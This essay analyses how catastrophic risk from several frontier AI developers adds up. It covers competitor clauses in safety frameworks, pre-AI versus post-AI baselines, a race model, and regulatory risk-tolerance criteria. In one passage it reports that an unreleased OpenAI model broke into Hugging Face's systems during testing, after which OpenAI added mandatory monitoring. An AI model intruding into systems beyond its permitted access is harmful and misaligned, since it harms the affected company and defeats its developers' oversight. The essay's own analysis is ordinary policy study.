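| Attacks that combine two developers' models | 0.10% | 0.03% to 0.28% | 28 pairs, each adding between 0.001% and 0.01% |
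| At least one catastrophe | 0.83% | 0.48% to 1.08% | the three entries rarely overlap |

Suppose a shared assumption about attackers could make every entry three times too high or too low. The range becomes 0.16% to 3.2%. This uncertainty matters far more here than the choice of β, so better evidence about attackers would improve the estimate of the total more than a more elaborate model of common causes would.

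The NRC distinguishes uncertainty about the inputs, about the choice of model, and about completeness, meaning whatever the analysts have left out. Analysts can vary the inputs and compare several models, but they can't calculate the effect of a scenario nobody has thought of, so no range will include it. The NRC's guidance includes monitoring, feedback and corrective action for such scenarios. A report on the total should therefore give its result alongside a list of the scenarios it excludes.

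The contributors to risk rank differently depending on the outcome. Failure at all eight developers together is the smallest entry in the table, at 0.01%, but it accounts for about four-fifths of the chance that two or more developers fail.

The most frequent events are also not always the most important. At the two-reactor site, Cooper and Kuritzky expect problems with the power grid to cut off both reactors about once in 160 years, and a loss of cooling water to affect both only about once in 29,000 years. But the loss of cooling water accounts for 25% of the risk of damage to both cores, and the grid for only 8%. Earthquakes account for more than half of that risk.

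## How one developer's release changes the others' risk

Adding up the developers' risks treats each 0.1% as fixed, but when one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, others may weaken theirs. Some safety frameworks explicitly allow this. Competition can have the same effect without any written rule, because testing and safeguards take time that a rival could use to get ahead.

### Clauses about competitors

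In October 2025, Williams and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of thirteen organisations. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table condenses the wording as of that date.

| Company | What the framework allowed | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | lowering required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures | October 2024 |
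| Google DeepMind | lowering the security of a model if public models with weaker security have similar abilities | February 2025 |
| Meta | treating a model as critical only if the harm would not occur without that particular model | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | counting only the help a model gives beyond existing tools, including open-weight models | February 2025 |
| Amazon | counting only the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools | February 2025 |
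| OpenAI | adjusting safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones | April 2025 |

Meta's rule has the same gap as the but-for test of causation, because if two models could each enable the same attack, neither counts as critical.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy was much stricter. It allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting government authorities.

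OpenAI attached the most conditions. It must rigorously confirm that the competitor's release has happened, judge that its own adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Even if OpenAI never uses this clause, competitors' models can influence its decisions, because its internal safety group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models as one factor when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient.

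Some of these clauses have changed, including Anthropic's, which it replaced in February 2026. The new policy sometimes requires Anthropic to produce an industry analysis covering what it knows about competitors' abilities and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

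OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company was still applying in September 2026, has a clause that lets it take competitors' weaker protections into account. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no such clause, but it doesn't replace the older document. Google kept a similar clause in its April 2026 framework.

According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies decide how well to protect their models from theft by comparing them with openly available ones. It is less clear whether companies may compare themselves with competitors when protecting against misuse or accidents.

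### When weaker safeguards make little difference

The developers argue that strict safeguards achieve little once an equivalent model is available without them. Anthropic said in its earlier policy that lowering its own safeguards would then add little risk. Google says that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include all six companies in the table. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that a fixed standard could hold back the companies that follow it while others continue with weaker safeguards.

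Whether the argument works depends on who the attackers are. In the earlier biological example, 20 groups seek help and each developer's safeguards fail 20% of the time. Suppose one developer weakens its safeguards so that they fail 80% of the time, and the other seven respond by weakening theirs until they fail 75% of the time. All seven are still "more protective" than the first.

| Illustrative total for eight developers | Each developer faces 20 different groups | The same 20 groups try every developer |
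|---|---|---|
| All safeguards fail 20% of the time | 0.80% | 0.42% |
| One developer's safeguards fail 80% of the time | 1.1% | 0.48% |
| The other seven developers' safeguards then fail 75% of the time | 3.0% | 0.50% |

If the same determined groups try every model, nearly all of them will have found help before the seven developers respond, so the response adds almost nothing to the total. If each developer has its own attackers, the response nearly triples the total. Real attackers probably fall between these two cases. The argument is even weaker for accidents, which increase with the number of users.

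A company that wanted to use such a clause properly would have to establish three things, as Williams and colleagues explain:

1. The competitor's model has crossed the capability threshold. Companies struggle to determine this even for their own models, and what a competitor publishes may be incomplete or exaggerated.
2. The competitor's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards confidential, and testing a model from outside may not reveal them all. Two companies can also get equal protection from different techniques.
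3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. The company has to decide what "meaningfully" means, and which safeguards it can relax by how much.

If a company had an 80% chance of getting each step right and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time. A company under commercial pressure is also more likely to make mistakes that favour relaxing its safeguards, such as overrating a competitor's model or underrating that model's protections. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks did not explain how companies would carry out these steps.

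The argument may not protect a company in court either. Williams and colleagues compare it to a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all the owners liable. A company that had recognised a danger, added safeguards and then removed them would also find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues present this as a plausible risk for companies but do not give a full legal analysis.

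### How a moving baseline hides a rising total

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) distinguishes two baselines for measuring the risk a model adds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

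Some companies have used a fixed baseline to assess a model's danger while letting competitors' releases affect the safeguards they require. OpenAI's definition of High for biology compares a model with the tools of 2021, but its competitor clause lets the required safeguards depend on what others have released. The Frontier Model Forum describes Anthropic's then-current policy similarly: it assessed a model before safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline, but took competitors into account when setting the safeguards. A model can therefore keep the same danger label while its required safeguards weaken.

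To see how the choice affects total risk, suppose the eight developers make 24 releases a year, each adding 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk. If every company accepts an increase of that size over the risk from what is already available, all 24 releases pass.

| Illustrative case | Added risk against a post-AI baseline | Added risk against a pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1st release | 0.02 points | 0.02 points |
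| 5th release | 0.02 points | 0.10 points |
| 24th release, after one year | 0.02 points | 0.48 points |
| 48th release, after two years | 0.02 points | 0.96 points |

Splitting a release gets around this kind of test too, since two steps of 0.01 points each look safer than one of 0.02.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual rise "risk creep" and accepts that marginal assessments may allow it. But it points out that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, analysts who compare current risk with 2023 will attribute some of the resulting danger to AI unless they adjust for it. A pre-AI baseline is also a poor measure of the effect of a single decision. If a new model matches one that anyone can already download, it may look very dangerous compared with 2023, even though cancelling the release would change little.

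Companies should therefore report both figures. The post-AI figure shows what a release changes, while the pre-AI figure shows how much risk AI has added so far and is the one to compare with a ceiling. Alaga and Chen similarly recommend that developers state their baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total by the time it becomes unacceptable.

European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This principle is known by its French initials, GAMAB ("globally at least as good"). If safeguards on the best existing AI models failed 20% of the time, a similar rule would let the next model's safeguards fail at most 20% of the time, even if a competitor had released a model whose safeguards failed 80% of the time. Williams and colleagues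 remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

GAMAB would still not cap the total risk from AI, because a new AI model often adds to those in use, whereas a new railway signalling system usually replaces an old one.

### A model of the race

Companies may also cut back on safety because they are afraid of falling behind. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this as a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI, with the following rules:

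- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. The higher μ is, the more the outcome depends on skill, and the less a team gains by cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

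Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting an equally careful rival win, so it gains εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

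s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if μ is at least en.

With μ at 4 and e at 1, teams in a race of four would take full precautions, while teams in a race of eight would choose a safety level of 0.5, raising the chance of disaster from zero to 50%. Every team in this model becomes less careful when more teams join, whereas a newcomer in the sums for separate developers added at most its own risk.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved versions in which teams know more. The table applies their formulas with μ at 4.

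| Chance of disaster in the model | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Eight teams, e = 1 | 50% | 56% | 59% |
| Eight teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 21% | 38% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore takes great risks when a rival is close, and fewer as its lead grows, until it takes none. This fits Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead.

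Adding teams to the race can lower the risk of disaster. When μ is 6, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The result about information is at most a reason to be careful about publishing detailed progress reports. It isn't an argument against publishing risk estimates, because the information in the model is about who is ahead, not how well anyone's safeguards work.

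These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one race with one winner, and only the winner's AI can do harm. Real companies sell competing products for years, and several of them could cause a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues suggest refinements such as enmity that varies between teams, vaguer information about capabilities, and teams that adjust to each other over time.

The model also assumes a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. If safeguards slowed teams down half as much, the score that decides the winner would be c − s/2, which has the same effect as doubling μ. For eight teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, with μ at 4 and e at 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to zero. Research that makes safeguards slow teams down less could therefore lower the risk even if the companies remain fierce rivals.

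### What companies have done under pressure

Anthropic cited competition when it weakened a commitment in its February 2026 policy change. Its first policy, as GovAI describes it, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The new policy dropped that promise. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost quotes a company statement that cites "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

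Anthropic gave up its commitment because of what it expected competitors to do. It feared that a careful developer would pause while others raced ahead with weak safeguards. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. If every developer acts on such expectations, commitments can weaken across the industry before anyone releases a badly protected model.

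The change is only partial evidence of a race, because it also removed Anthropic's incentive to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but competitors can't count on it to pause as they could if it had promised to.

The change may have affected other companies' commitments too. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't keep one.

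OpenAI's behaviour in August 2026 is evidence to the contrary. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. It also made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% extra computing.

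OpenAI slowed down after a serious incident involving its own model, which it had not been monitoring because it had underestimated what the model could do. In a pure race, it would have had little reason to slow down on its own. The episode shows that a company will sometimes do so for a few weeks after a scare, but it is weaker evidence that one would stop for many months because of a risk that had not yet caused any trouble.

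### What feedback does to the total

A simple sum shows how much these reactions could matter. Suppose each of the eight developers would have a risk of 0.1% if it ignored the others, and that its risk rises by 5% of every rival's risk. With seven rivals at 0.1%, each developer's risk first rises to 0.135%. Since all the rivals have now become riskier too, it rises again, to 0.147% and then to 0.152%. In general, if b is the base risk, k is the share passed on from each rival and n is the number of developers, each one's risk r settles where

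r = b + k(n − 1)r, so r = b ÷ (1 − k(n − 1)).

For the eight developers, that is 0.1% divided by 0.65, or about 0.154% each.

| Illustrative share passed on from each rival (k) | Risk of each developer | At least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100% | 0.80% |
| 5% | 0.154% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0.333% | 2.6% |
| 14.3% or more | never settles | as high as the failure of all safeguards allows |

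The last row is a limit of the formula. In the biological example, a developer's risk can't exceed 0.5%, because its safeguards can't fail more than 100% of the time. The table also assumes that the developers fail independently and react equally to all their rivals. A developer would probably react more to its closest competitor than to one far behind.

Because of feedback, a new developer can raise total risk by more than its own risk. If k is 5%, a ninth developer would have a risk of about 0.17%, but its arrival would raise the total by 0.27 percentage points, from 1.22% to 1.49%. The rest of the increase comes from the other eight developers, which all become slightly less careful. An assessment of marginal risk that holds competitors' behaviour fixed would leave out that part of the increase.

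Improvements spread in the same way. If one of the eight developers halved its base risk, the other seven would become a little more careful in response, so the total risk would fall by about 0.08 points instead of 0.05.

The 5% is an assumption, and analysts have no good way to measure the real figure yet. They can still ask each developer what it would do if a competitor released a similar model with weak safeguards, and calculate a separate total for that scenario. They should also check whether a developer's estimate already allows for such reactions, to avoid counting them twice.

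### Whether a careful leader lowers the others' risk

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), claims that his company influences competitors strongly enough to reduce total catastrophic risk. He calls the idea a "Race to the Top". He means that a company can show that responsible practices are possible, then use market forces to make others adopt them. He doesn't mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Competitors can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses can improve public oversight.

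Amodei's most specific example is hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he says, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Williams and colleagues mention other commercial rewards for safety, including customers' trust, more influence over future regulation and protection from reputational damage.

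Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence over others when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy, though he argues that AI companies now need to slow down together.

He claims that total risk is lower with Anthropic than it would be without it. The illustrative case shows how much influence a developer needs over the others for that to be true. Suppose one of the eight developers is a careful leader with a risk of 0.05%, and the other seven would have a risk of 0.1% each without it. The leader lowers the total only if it gets the others to cut their risk by more than 7%. If its lead also makes the others 10% riskier by speeding up the field, it has to get them to cut that higher risk by about 16%.

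There is some evidence that a leading company's policy influences others, though it doesn't show by how much. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum counted more than a dozen frameworks within two years. Not all of this is due to a leading company, since OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework traces its approach partly to a proposal by METR. The clauses about competitors also spread after Anthropic added its broader version in October 2024, and five other large companies had adopted related provisions by the following April. Companies may have arrived at these clauses separately, but the timing suggests that a leader's exceptions can spread as easily as its safeguards.

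Anthropic's current policy includes two promises to keep up with competitors on safety. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their protection and delay its own models until it does.

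The second promise is stronger, but it binds Anthropic only if every relevant competitor meets the standard. If Anthropic had seven such competitors, each with an independent 90% chance of meeting the standard, all seven would meet it only 48% of the time.

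## Setting the collective tolerance

None of the developers' promises limits the total risk. A collective tolerance would limit it, but someone has to decide how often society will accept a catastrophe of a given size. Regulators of chemical plants, railways and reactors have set numerical limits of this kind for decades, some thousands of times stricter than others.

### Individual and societal risk

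A regulator can limit the risk to each person, the chance of many deaths at once, or both. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* illustrates the difference with a car that has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of killing someone through a technical failure. A driver might accept that risk, since about 4 in 100,000 people in the Netherlands die in traffic each year. If the manufacturer sells 1,000 cars, one person dies about every hundred years. If it sells 10 million, about 100 people die every year, although each driver's risk is the same.

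The gap is far wider with AI because the harm could fall on anyone in the world. Suppose each catastrophe kills 1,000 of the world's eight billion people at random. The eight developers' combined risk of 0.8% a year then gives each person about a 1 in a billion chance of dying each year. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats an individual risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Even seven such catastrophes every year would meet that standard. A collective tolerance for AI therefore has to limit societal risk.

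### Reading an F-N curve

On an F-N curve, a point at 100 deaths and 1 in 1,000 means that accidents killing 100 or more people happen on average once in 1,000 years. The curve can never rise towards the right, because every accident that kills 1,000 people also counts as one that kills at least 100. To set a limit, a regulator draws a line on the same graph, and the curve has to stay below it at every death toll. Both axes are normally logarithmic, so the line is straight if it has the form

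F = C ÷ Nᵃ,

where C sets how strict the limit is and −a is the slope. With a slope of −1, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times as rare.

The US Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020) is the broadest comparison of such limits here. Ehrhart and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, who wrote it, call a slope of −1 risk-neutral. If a plant's curve follows such a line exactly, accidents killing 10 to 100 people cause as many deaths in the long run as accidents killing 100 to 1,000. A slope of −2 allows the larger accidents to cause only a tenth as many deaths as the smaller ones, so a regulator that chooses it is more averse to large accidents. The terms aren't settled, though, and the International Maritime Organization recommends −1 as an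 expression of risk aversion.

People do seem to mind one accident with ten deaths more than ten accidents with one death each, but that does not mean a regulator should. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, said that research had cast doubt on building this aversion into the mathematics. It told inspectors to use the expected number of deaths instead. For AI, the case for giving larger accidents extra weight is much stronger at the top of the scale, where a society might never recover, than between 100 deaths and 1,000.

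The slope also shows where most of the harm lies. Suppose the eight developers' 0.8% is the annual chance of a catastrophe that kills 1,000 people or more, and that one in ten of these kills a million or more. The frequency then falls tenfold while the death toll rises a thousandfold, a slope of about −1/3. Catastrophes that kill a million or more would cause at least 800 deaths a year on average, while the rest would cause about seven if each killed exactly 1,000 people. A tolerance needs limits at several death tolls, because a developer could otherwise meet it while still running most of the risk in expected deaths.

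### The British, Dutch and American criteria

HSE's 2001 document sets limits for both individual and societal risk. For individuals, a yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public and above 1 in 1,000 for most workers. For societal risk, HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit is a single point on the graph of frequency against death toll, and HSE extended it to other death tolls with a slope of −1 in its guidance for inspectors.

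The Dutch limit for fixed installations is 1 in 1,000 a year divided by the square of the death toll. It starts at about ten deaths, where it is 1 in 100,000 a year, and falls to 1 in 10 million a year at 100 deaths.

| Highest yearly frequency for one site | British line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
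| 1,000 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead started from the principle that nuclear power should not add significantly to the risks people already run. It turned this into a goal that the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person near a plant, should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. In the early 1980s about 1 American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, so the goal works out at 1 in 2 million a year. A second, qualitative goal is that the risk to society from nuclear plants should be comparable to or lower than the risk from competing ways to generate electricity. The NRC uses its goals mainly to judge whether plants in general need new safety requirements.

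The NRC's 0.1% is a share of an existing risk, but it is easy to misread as an absolute probability. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) offers the NRC's rule as a model for AI but describes it as a 0.1% limit on the chance of increasing residents' cancer risk. A 0.1% chance of death would be 2,000 times the American goal.

### How a figure for a cluster became a limit for one site

HSE based its criterion for societal risk on the Canvey Island case. Parliament discussed the reports on the island's plants, and ministers judged that the risk was just tolerable after the improvements. An HSE advisory committee later endorsed that limit for transporting dangerous goods.

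In 1992 HSE gave a figure of 1 in 5,000 for more than 1,500 casualties at Canvey, but in 2001 it applied the same figure to an accident with 50 or more deaths. A line with a slope of −1 through the 2001 point allows 1,500 deaths only once in 150,000 years, so the new limit is about thirty times as strict at that scale.

In another respect, HSE loosened the limit. The Canvey estimates covered seven existing sites belonging to several companies, but the 2001 criterion applies to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical units that one company controls in one location. A number that came from a cluster of sites therefore became a limit for each site. If seven companies had neighbouring sites, each could use the full 1 in 5,000, and people living nearby could face an accident with 50 or more deaths about once in 700 years. Britain had adopted no other criterion for societal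 risk, so no limit applied to the seven sites' combined risk.

The same thing happens nationally. HSE later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the criterion. Together, those 50 sites alone would have at least a 1% chance each year of an accident on that scale. According to its guidance for inspectors, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions where societal risk was the only problem. HSE instead asked companies to take cheap measures voluntarily and to replace dangerous plant when it wore out.

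AI regulators could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose a government decides to accept a total risk of at most 0.1% a year from all eight developers. If a later rule sets 0.1% as the limit for each developer, the permitted total becomes 0.8%, even though nobody decided to raise it. A published tolerance should always state whether it covers one developer or all of them together.

### As low as reasonably practicable

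In British practice, companies may have to reduce a risk even when it is already below the upper limit. HSE divides risks into three regions. It rules out risks in the top region whatever their benefits, except in unusual circumstances, and normally requires no further action on those in the bottom region. Companies must reduce risks in the middle region until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

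The test goes back to Edwards v. National Coal Board, a 1949 court case about the roof of a coal mine. As HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* reports the judgment, the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". The burden of proof is on the owner, and the courts have since said little about how large a disproportion counts as gross. HSE's guidance for inspectors mentions a suggested maximum cost of ten times the benefit, with the multiple rising as the risk approaches the upper limit. It valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008.

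Suppose a safeguard would halve one AI developer's 0.1% yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills 1,000 people. It would save half a life a year on average, worth about £0.8 million. If the developer must spend up to ten times the value of the lives saved, it would have to adopt the safeguard at any cost up to £8 million a year. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the limit would be £8 billion a year.

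A ceiling alone gives companies no reason to reduce risk further once they are under it, and ALARP corrects that. HSE also expects established good practice as a minimum, so a company can't avoid ordinary precautions by producing a low risk estimate. That would be useful for AI, where the estimates are so poor. Koessler and colleagues cite critics who call ALARP vague and say it encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation. ALARP also can't replace a ceiling, because eight developers could each do everything reasonable and still pose more risk together than anyone would accept.

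### Three ways to choose a level

Koessler and colleagues find that regulators have mainly used three methods: looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits.

HSE used everyday risks as a benchmark for its nuclear criteria. This is attractive because people have in some sense already agreed to that level of risk. But people choose most everyday risks, such as driving, whereas they can't opt out of an epidemic. The Federal Railroad Administration's survey cites a finding that the public accepts about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. Everyday risks also tend to kill only a few people at a time, so they mostly provide a limit on individual risk, a limit that hardly restricts AI.

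A regulator could adapt the NRC's method to whole events and require that AI add no more than 0.1% to the existing frequency of disasters of the same size. That might work for disasters that kill thousands, because there is a record of wars, epidemics and earthquakes on that scale. It gets harder for larger disasters, which have fewer precedents. People also didn't agree to those past disasters, so their frequency is a weak guide to what people will accept from a company.

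Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere. This has led to some agreement on individual risk, where many use a limit of 1 in a million a year. Their limits on societal risk differ much more. The table applies the formulas in the Federal Railroad Administration's survey to accidents that kill 1,000 or more people.

| Criterion | Unacceptable above | Acceptable or negligible below |
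|---|---|---|
| Britain, transport of dangerous goods | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| American standard for liquefied natural gas plants | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Belgium, fixed installations | 1 in 100 million | the same |
| Netherlands, fixed installations | 1 in 1 billion | the same |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and 100-metre stretches of road tunnel | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

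Koessler and colleagues say the survey's acceptable frequencies range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. They give 1 in a million for British transport, but the survey's formula produces 1 in 10 million. Even using the formula's result, the Swiss level of 1 in 100 billion is 10,000 times as strict as the British one.

Some of the difference comes from what the limits cover. The Swiss one applies to a short piece of tunnel, while the British one protects communities along a whole route. Ehrhart and colleagues recommend judging the entire route, because otherwise a long route can pass with a higher total risk than a short one. Anyone who copies a limit for AI also has to account for how much it covers. The British line allows a single site to cause 1,000 deaths once in 100,000 years. If all 1,400 British sites could cause such an accident and ran at that limit, the national chance of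 one would be about 1.4% a year. An AI regulator could use the same criterion to justify an annual limit of 0.001% or 1.4%, depending on whether it compared the AI industry to one site or to all of them.

Weighing costs against benefits looks better suited to a technology with no close equivalent. The maritime industry has done this most systematically. Its regulators started with aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They estimated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and then applied the same ratio to shipping.

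Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, it leaves out much of the value of scientific advances. It also doesn't show who receives the benefits and who bears the risks. A farmer who never uses AI would share the risk of an engineered epidemic with the developers' shareholders. HSE objects that weighing costs and benefits sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify any risk. It therefore uses a fixed limit for the highest risks and compares costs with benefits below that limit, which seems the right order for AI too.

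### Harms beyond the range of any criterion

Regulators wrote these criteria for accidents that kill tens, hundreds or perhaps thousands of people. Switzerland defines its upper limit only up to 10,000 deaths. Belgium and Hong Kong permit no accident with more than 1,000 deaths, which amounts to requiring a frequency of zero, something no analyst could prove.

Catastrophes from AI could be far larger, and some researchers and company leaders take seriously the possibility of human extinction. The next table shows the yearly chance of extinction that each criterion would allow if extended to eight billion deaths. Because extinction would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals the chance that it happens, so limits on individual risk apply directly.

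| Criterion, stretched to extinction | Permitted yearly chance |
|---|---|
| British limit on individual risk to the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| American nuclear goal | 1 in 2 million |
| British societal line | 1 in 800 billion |
| Dutch societal line | 1 in 64,000 billion billion |

These results are useless as guidance. The first would allow roughly a 1% chance of extinction per century, and no conceivable evidence could show that a company met the last.

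The other methods fail here as well. Nobody has ever accepted a known yearly chance of extinction in exchange for an everyday benefit. In a cost-benefit analysis at HSE's £1.65 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost about £13 quadrillion. A 1 in a million yearly chance of extinction would count as a loss of £13 billion a year, so any industry with larger yearly benefits would pass the test. But economists derive the value per life from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, so it doesn't fit a choice about whether everyone dies. The calculation also leaves out the people who would never be born.

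A collective tolerance should therefore set separate limits for catastrophes of different sizes. For catastrophes that kill up to perhaps a few thousand people, a government can start from existing criteria, adjust them to the size of the industry and defend the result. The illustrative limit of 0.1% a year for all eight developers, if applied to catastrophes with more than 1,000 deaths, equals the combined allowance of a hundred British chemical sites. For disasters that kill millions, the permitted probability should fall at least in proportion to the death toll. There is no existing limit for extinction to copy, so anyone who proposes one has to justify it from scratch.

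### Proposals, polls and estimates for AI

The proposals for AI are mostly vaguer than those for liquefied gas. Campos and colleagues use 10% a year for attacks on critical infrastructure as an example of how to write a tolerance, not as a recommended level. Miotti, who works for the campaign group Control AI, proposes that an international body set a maximum for extinction risk, but he doesn't suggest a number. Companies training very large models would have to show in advance that they would stay below the maximum.

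In October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would accept "bounded risks" that people understand, including some hacks and scams, in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, but not "the really catastrophic risk" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*). Taken literally, that is a tolerance of zero, which OpenAI can't meet while it trains frontier models. If he means that the risk should be very small, he hasn't yet said how small.

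Miotti cites polls from 2023 that give some idea of the public's attitude. In American surveys by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 83% thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, 82% wanted to slow its development, and 8% wanted to speed it up. In a British poll that Control AI commissioned, 78% supported a global watchdog and 74% wanted the government to stop AI from reaching superhuman abilities. Both organisations want tighter rules, the polls are three years old, and none of these questions measured how much risk people would accept. A better survey would describe a specific benefit, such as faster cures, and have people state what yearly chance of a thousand or a million deaths they would accept in exchange. The answers would probably be rough, since few people intuitively grasp the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

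Some company leaders have estimated the risk itself. In 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Spread evenly over 20 years, for illustration, that would be 0.5% to 1.4% a year. Such estimates don't show how much risk the leaders would accept. Amodei thinks his company reduces the total risk, so he can consistently work on AI without regarding 10% as acceptable. Others inside the companies clearly don't regard that level of risk as acceptable. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives".

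### Arguments against a fixed number

Some people would rather have no number at all. HSE warns against treating its own criteria as rigid. It says that its limits on individual risk "rarely bite", because most industries do much better and because public concern often decides the matter first. In the late 1990s, for example, the yearly risk of death from gas in British homes was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the level that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm action, because some landlords were putting tenants in danger to save the cost of a simple safety check, an unfairness that the average risk did not reflect.

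A numerical tolerance can also distract from whether anyone can control the hazard. Britain banned the chemical 2-naphthylamine in 1967 because it causes cancer and is very hard to contain, and regulators didn't need to calculate an acceptable frequency first. Someone who believes that nobody can yet control highly capable AI could argue for a ban on the same grounds, and a tolerance of 1 in a million would be irrelevant if no developer could show that they met it.

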